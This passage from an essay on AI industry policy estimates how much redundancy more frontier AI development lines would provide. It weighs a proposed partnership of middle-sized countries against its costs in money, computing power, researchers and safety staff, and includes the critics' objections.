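Suppose each line has a 10 percent yearly chance of failing for its own reasons, each country has a 1 percent yearly chance of permanently stopping all its lines, and the world has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of an event that ends every line. If no failed line is refounded, the chance that at least one of the eleven lines survives ten years is 92 percent. It would be 85 percent if all eleven were in one country, and 62 percent for the three American leaders alone.

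On these assumptions, a twelfth line would raise the 92 percent by about 0.4 percentage points if it were American and by 0.9 points if it were in a country that has none. (All the inputs are again illustrative.)

### What another line would cost

Abecassis and colleagues propose adding a line of this kind through a partnership of middle-sized countries, and they reject three alternatives. Countries that buy American or Chinese models could lose access to them. Countries that adopt open-weight models would be behind the frontier, and new releases might stop once governments consider them too dangerous to publish. If each government backed one company as a national champion, the countries would duplicate the expense and probably fall behind.

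Five national champions would be five development lines, while pooling their efforts in a partnership might leave only one. This is a disadvantage for redundancy, though it matters less for national independence, the proposal's main aim. The suggested shared pretraining effort would be the foundation for many products, so a flaw at that stage could reach all of them. However, one line near the frontier may be a better backup than five that are years behind.

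A group of rich countries could afford at least a first attempt. European Union commitments to AI computing centres exceed €20 billion, roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028. But the partnership would need a succession of models, each with its own experiments and failed attempts, and a new cluster every few years. Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend about $800 billion on computing, so the 2025 projections may greatly understate the cost of keeping up. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership needn't match the leaders' spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with less. They also want it to bet on new methods, which could make its models more independent of the others but would increase the risk of falling behind.

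Computing power is harder to secure than the budget suggests. The partnership could start by renting it, but according to the paper, this would leave it exposed to the foreign companies that own the machines. Even with its own data centres, it would need American-designed chips.

The proposal's outlook on talent is more optimistic. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either work in or come from a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who emigrated to California years ago, so it indicates how many researchers the partnership might approach, not how many would come. Money alone may not persuade them. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of computing power and data but seemed to struggle because it had too few leading researchers.

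Other commentators are less sure that the project is worth its cost. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, counts himself a critic of national frontier projects but accepts that the evidence increasingly supports the fears behind them. He argues that a country that really wants independence has to compete using methods known to work, which would be difficult for middle-sized countries. His advice conflicts with the proposal's bets on new methods, and following it would probably produce a line more like the existing ones. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, question whether the industry needs more competitors. They point out that it is highly innovative with only a few companies, and that some market power can encourage innovation by making it more profitable.

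A new line would also need people to check its models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety at the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, three lines could have 100 each, but eleven would have about 27. The lines can share published research, so they would not each have to repeat all of the work. But each developer still needs its own people to test its models, watch how customers use them and investigate incidents.

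If the partnership hired its safety team from Anthropic or Google, it would weaken the development lines it was meant to back up. Training new specialists would avoid this but take longer. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a public commitment to responsible development would attract researchers who are uneasy about working for the existing companies. If the commitment brought new people into safety work, the partnership could add a line without draining staff from the others.
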